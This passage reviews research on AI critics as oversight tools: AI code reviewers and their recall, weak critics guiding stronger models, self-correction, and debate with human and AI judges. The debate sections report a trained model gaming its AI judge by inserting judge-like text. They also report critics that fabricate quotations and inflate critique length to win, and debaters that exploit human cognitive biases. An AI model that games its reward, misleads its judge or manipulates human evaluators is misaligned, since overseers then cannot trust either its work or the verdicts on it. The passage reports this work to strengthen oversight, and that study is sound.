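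Google had part of this problem with AutoCommenter, an earlier tool that checks whether code follows good practice. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) compared 6,000 pairs of code versions from before and after review. In half of them, the tool's comment no longer applied to the final version. But the programmer had directly fixed the problem in only about 80% of those cases, and had presumably removed or rewritten the lines for other reasons in the rest, so the estimated success rate fell from 50% to 40%.

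Two independent studies examined comments in open-source projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers in 341 projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, in 239 projects. Each team measured something different:

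| Reviewer | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, used inside OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | The author fixed the problem | About 40% |
| Copilot, open-source projects | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, open-source projects | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
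| CodeRabbit, open-source projects | A developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. A programmer can mark a discussion as resolved after rejecting the comment, and can also accept a comment without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that the programmer had accepted the comment in 114. The reviewers also comment on different things. Functional defects accounted for 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, which were often about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code.

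People were more likely to act on a comment if it included replacement code they could apply directly. This was the best predictor among the features that Cynthia and colleagues examined.

Lin and colleagues' figure is probably the least flattering because of how they chose their sample. CodeRabbit had written 332,693 comments on specific lines in these projects, but the researchers kept only the roughly 9% that got a reply from a developer. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree with a comment, and may fix the code without replying when they agree.

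The developers' replies are still useful because they give reasons. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the sample, and the remaining 7.3% started a discussion. False alarms made up 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all the comments in the sample. In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop that the server prevented, but the code under review did not show that safeguard. In another 42% of rejections, the comment was valid but the developer did not want to act on it, for instance because the code was only a prototype. Whether a developer accepted or rejected a comment therefore does not establish whether it was correct.

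Merge rates are not a reliable measure of how useful AI reviewers are. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to poor AI comments, because most of the abandoned pull requests had few comments containing keywords for serious problems, but they did not analyse the comments on merged pull requests in the same way. Maintainers may also not bother to comment on proposals they don't intend to accept, which would lower the merge rate of the group with only AI comments.

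What happens to the code later may be a better guide. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the coding-agent company OpenHands, describes a critic that scores an agent's whole attempt at a task. OpenHands measured how often the critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark-style data scored 0.45 to 0.48 on real work. Training on whether people merged the code raised the score to 0.58, and training on whether the code survived afterwards raised it to 0.69.

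### How many bugs the reviewer misses

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured AI reviewers' recall on 1,800 past pull requests with known bugs, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. In the open-source set, human reviewers had caught half the bugs before the merge, and the other half were discovered later. The AI reviewers could search the codebase and run code, and nobody told them there was a bug to find.

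The best automatic reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments. The average of these two rates was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's code than on the open-source projects, partly because fewer of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines alone (22.8%, compared with 46.1%). The reviewers could also run code, but even Opus 5 did so in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

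These results probably overstate recall for bugs in general, because this kind of benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually found. Precision is also unknown. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, most of which must have been about something other than the known bug, and Yang and colleagues did not check whether those comments were right.

People and the best AI reviewer would together catch an estimated 82.1% of the bugs. This estimate adds the half that human reviewers had already caught to the 64.2% of the other half that the AI caught. Nobody worked with the AI to produce the figure, so it assumes that people will review just as carefully when they know that an AI has already looked.

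### Trusting a clean review

That assumption may be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that people were already starting to do this. On Yang and colleagues' figures, the best AI reviewer working alone would miss 28 of every 100 bugs, compared with 18 if people kept checking as before.

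The most detailed field evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

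The company filled the gap mainly with AI. The share of pull requests that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the extra work people took on was approving pull requests without comment.

Reverts, which undo a merged change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reverts would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. OpenAI also says it has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, but gives no numbers. The company's records cannot show that AI reviews made people careless, because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle and may have run out of time.

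Human reviewers are also commenting less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how many comments people wrote per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others.

Even attentive reviewers may not benefit much from AI-written reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received such reviews of the code they were checking. The reviews redirected the experts' attention. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

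AI review can add to people's work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers had about 10% more pull requests to review and 14% more review comments on each. Human-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed were merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts took longer. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick feedback encourages people to submit more. But the maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work.

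Meta has set explicit rules for which code changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first excludes sensitive code and then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. For code written by staff, normally only the safest 5% of changes qualify. An AI reviewer must then put every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

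The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Meta reverted the reviewed changes a third as often as its other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had selected them because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. To find out what human reviewers would have caught, Meta could have them check a random sample of the approved changes and count the serious bugs they find.

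## Critics weaker than, or the same as, the model they check

A model that reviews its own code, as OpenAI's Codex does, may again miss faults that it overlooked while writing. The developer of the strongest model on the market has no stronger model to use as a critic. The usual argument for using an equal or weaker critic is that checking work is often easier than producing it.

The logic puzzle 3-SAT illustrates the argument. The solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding such values may take a lot of trial and error, but a single broken condition proves an answer wrong. A critic that could never solve the puzzle can still point to a broken condition, and anyone can confirm it. An essay with a doubtful conclusion has no flaw that is as easy to point out.

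### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained one model both to summarise some aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight of the model's critiques. Those people found about 50% more faults than people who saw no critiques, even when the same model had written the summary. Many of the extra faults were minor, and most of the model's critiques were about missing material.

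To check whether people were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to see. Readers noticed the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers' complaints, so precision hardly fell, unlike in the later tests of CriticGPT.

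The critic was useful even though it was no better than the people it helped. Saunders and colleagues had told people to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the model could catch things they had skipped. Human critiques were much more helpful than the model's, and people could do the whole task in about ten minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a critic makes reviewers more thorough, but it did not test whether a critic can help people judge work they would not otherwise understand.

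### Telling that an answer is wrong, and explaining why

A model that can fault its own summary might have been able to write a better one. Saunders and colleagues studied this by comparing three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

| Ability | How the researchers got the answer |
|---|---|
| Producing | They took one answer |
| Telling good from bad | They took two answers and kept the one the model rated less likely to be flawed |
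| Explaining the flaw | They took two answers, had the model criticise both, and kept the one with the less serious flaw, as judged by a person or an exact checker |

If the second method gives better answers than the first, the model can recognise some of its own bad work. If the second method also does better than the third, the model can apparently detect flaws it does not describe, and those do not help a human reviewer.

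Using the model's ratings or its critiques to choose among several answers generally beat taking one answer. Ratings picked better answers than critiques for summaries and 3-SAT, while critiques did better for adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a passage. On summaries, the gap between ratings and critiques was about the same for large models as for small ones, so there was no sign that bigger models would close it.

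The gap does not prove that the model had identified specific flaws and left them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might mark an answer down because it reads like the work of a careless writer, without finding any specific flaw. The comparison also favoured critiques, because the model could offer a doubtful criticism and leave the checker to reject it if it was false.

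*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in some models from 2024 and 2025. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the error. Models were worst at criticising arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human experts in only 26%, which suggests that some of the cases were ambiguous.

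Extra information can make up for some lack of ability. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 a correct solution to compare with the flawed one, it identified the same first error as the expert on 78.5% of the science questions. The best model without a correct solution did so on 69.1%.

### A weak critic and a strong author

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, require a critic only to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a condition the answering model may have missed. The critic need not solve the problem or even find the error. In their main test of reasoning models, Qwen3-8B answered a question, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B criticised the answer, and Qwen3-8B then revised it.

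The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The small model scored 40.00% by itself and the large one 71.67%. With the small model's critiques, the large one scored 75.00%. The two years contain only 60 problems, so the percentages convert to these totals:

| Set-up | Solved in 1 attempt | In 2 | In 4 | In 8 | In 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
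| Small model alone | 24 | 31 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Large model alone | 43 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 52 |
| Large model with the small model's critiques | 45 | 49 | 49 | 51 | 54 |

The improvement from 71.67% to 75.00% amounts to two more problems solved. The paper's one-attempt score counts only the first attempt at each problem, so each figure rests on a single run, and Jin and colleagues give no error bars. Even if the critiques corrected two answers and spoiled none, two changes that were each as likely to help as to hurt would both help a quarter of the time. There was no gain with two or four attempts. Those scores count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which helps only a user who can recognise the right one.

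The experiment also never had the large model revise its work without a critique, so the results cannot show how much it would have improved from revision alone.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that a second look at an answer may help a good deal, even when the critique is bad. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the larger model Phi-4 satisfied 77.8% of the prompts at least once in 16 attempts, and 90.8% with critiques from a smaller related model. The researchers then reused a single bad critique for all 16 attempts, where possible one that had led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Phi-4 still reached 88.0%. On hard science questions, however, the quality of the critique seemed to matter. Ordinary critiques raised the score from 83.8% to 90.4%, but with bad ones it was 83.3%.

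Jin and colleagues also used critiques from a weaker model for training. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, then trained the strong model to give the answer it would have given with the critique, but without seeing it. The strong model's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. Its score on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

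The researchers needed to know the answers to choose the critiques and to see when the model performed best, although the weak critic did not need to know them. Where nobody has the answers, a developer would have to find another way to discard misleading critiques.

### Teaching a critic when to leave an answer alone

Bad advice can make a correct answer wrong, so a critic has to judge whether the answer needs changing before it suggests how to change it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that the obvious way of training a critic neglects this judgement. In their setup, one model answered a question, a critic that started from the same base model commented on the answer, and the first model revised it.

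At first, Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct. This made the critic cautious. It rarely led the answering model to abandon a correct answer, but it also got few wrong answers corrected. They also tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became correct, 0.2 when a correct answer stayed correct, and 0 when the final answer was wrong. This made the critic more aggressive, so it got more errors corrected but still spoiled correct answers.

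Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly saying whether the original answer is right. In the second, the reward is

*reward* = *r* + 0.2 × *v* − *penalty*

where *r* is 1 if the revised answer is correct, *v* is 1 if the critic's verdict on the original was correct, and the penalty grows as the critic drifts away from its first-stage behaviour. The last two terms stop the critic from losing its judgement while it learns to give better advice.

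The table shows the author's accuracy on two sets of mathematics questions. The ordinary critic learned only by imitating example critiques.

| Author and questions | No critic | Ordinary critic | Two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, MATH | 36.9% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, AQuA | 50.0% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
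| 7-billion-parameter model, AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

On AQuA, the ordinary critic did more harm than good. On MATH, the smaller two-stage critic gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the ordinary one. This higher accuracy probably explains part of the improvement.

Answering, criticising and revising takes more computing than writing one answer, so Xi and colleagues compared it with generating three times as many answers and taking the most common one. They found that the cycle of criticism and revision used computing more efficiently. The larger critic also helped on questions unlike those in its training, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on simple word problems but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on questions about theorems.

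These results show that a critic can help an author model of the same size. But training the critic required thousands of questions with known answers, and the researchers had also trained the author model to revise its work in response to critiques.

### Models checking their own reasoning

Self-criticism has a poor record without special training or outside help. Xi and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and others, 2023) for the finding that prompting a model to criticise itself tends to fail without an outside check on whether the answer is right. Many earlier successes had relied on such a check. If a program has already found that an answer is wrong, the critic only has to suggest a correction and cannot change a right answer to a wrong one.

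Newer reasoning models often check their work, but they may still miss their own mistakes. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of four open models. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning never mentioned the error and reached the wrong conclusion.

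The models rarely recovered like this from errors they had made themselves. The smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the ordinary school problems. It went on to give the right answer on 1.9% of the problems, or about one in nine of those it had got wrong. The other models did no better. A planted error may be easy to notice because the model would seldom make it, whereas the model's own remaining errors are ones it has already failed to catch. These models were fairly small, and the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

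A model acting as a judge may also favour its own work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and others, which found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured their own outputs and longer answers, and were influenced by the order of the answers. Using a separate model as the judge removes the direct conflict of interest, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

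*SLMJury* (2026) measured the effect of shared mistakes when several small models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, was right 89.61% of the time. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The best judges shared most of their mistakes, so combining them barely improved accuracy. Two of the three models on the best panel came from the same family, but none of the other nine panels did better.

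### What debate adds to a critique

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Unlike a single critique, debate lets the model that gave the answer reply to its critic. It can point to the line that disproves an invented flaw, while the critic can direct the judge to a false step, which may be much easier to check than the whole argument. Supporters hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose, making honesty the best way to win.

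Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found debate better than consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

That comparison favours debate, since few users ask an adviser to argue for something false. The results also depend on whether the judge can see the evidence. In the most successful early trials, the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, so part of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Later trials without hidden evidence had weaker or mixed results.

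Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. In their setup, the author model chose its own answer, the critic could agree with it, and the judge could see the whole problem. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

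In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

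Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so in these tests a single critique worked as well as a debate and used less compute. Rebuttals may have had little to correct because nobody had trained the critics to win by misleading the judge.

### When the critic learns to win

Training rewards both sides for misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge. RLAIF is like RLHF, but with an AI model instead of people giving the marks. The judge was not given the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure what was happening.

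Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By about 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge gave higher scores even as the model's accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If the judge gave the author a mark of *r*, between 0 and 1, the critic got 1 − *r*. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

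The critic learned to attack almost every solution, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct ones, because its reward was higher when the author lost. In early experiments, it also wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

Letting the author reply to the critic had no clear benefit with the stronger judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the author's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Allowing a reply then made the judge more reliable and the author more accurate. Rebuttals therefore seem most useful when the critic has learned to make false claims that the judge cannot detect.

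### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, and 507 human judges across five experiments each made one decision. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

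In the main experiment, reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five judgements wrong. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower. The gap of about nine points between the final scores is therefore a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage.

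AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Both began with much more knowledge than the human judges, which left less for a debate to correct.

Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no group method significantly helped AI judges. When copies of one model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, so mixing models may help more in a discussion than in *SLMJury*'s simple vote.

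A skilled debater can take advantage of people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit common biases without changing the evidence. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

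The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Showing each order to half the judges would stop either side from benefiting overall, but individual judges would still tend to favour the side that spoke first.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. Their results show that an opponent does not remove the effect of slanted arguments. Such arguments might have misled people more without an opponent, but the study had no consultancy group to test this.

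### What the theory promises

Researchers who study debate mathematically try to establish when an honest debater can always win. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater can recognise the conclusion as false but cannot find the faulty step. Elasky and colleagues describe two responses by Brown-Cohen and others. A 2023 design lets the honest side win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. A 2025 design is meant to make tangled arguments less effective.

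These results depend on the judge being able to settle the small questions that remain at the end. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others showing that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic errors. The analysis suggests a varied jury as a possible remedy. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* account for human error, since they depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

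If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if a person makes the same mistake each time, the second and third checks may add nothing. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that debaters could learn to cause such repeated mistakes.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the models cooperate to narrow their dispute to a simpler point that the judge can verify. The paper argues that this suits a much weaker judge better than having the models compete to persuade it. The method would presumably need protection against models that agree on a false claim.

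### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all the clear successes for weaker or equal critics come from mathematics, programming and logic, where researchers can check the final answer. Jin and colleagues used known answers to choose critiques, and Xi and colleagues used them to reward critics. DeepMind trained its debaters without known answers, but its researchers still needed them to check that the judge remained reliable. Someone using the same method to train a model to give career advice could not easily tell whether a 150-word limit had stopped the critic from misleading the judge.

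Kenton and colleagues say it is unknown whether the benefits of debate carry over to such tasks, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Even in mathematics, they checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct.

Checking an answer may also be no easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change, where judging a criticism might require an economic forecast, and judging the forecast might require predicting the effects of climate change. Reviewers may want different things, too. When two people compared the same summaries or critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, and for some tasks no answer would satisfy everyone.

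Planted flaws can partly replace an answer key. Saunders and colleagues could count how often readers found the deliberate flaw in a misleading summary, but they had to rely on the writers' opinions to judge whether readers' other complaints were valid.
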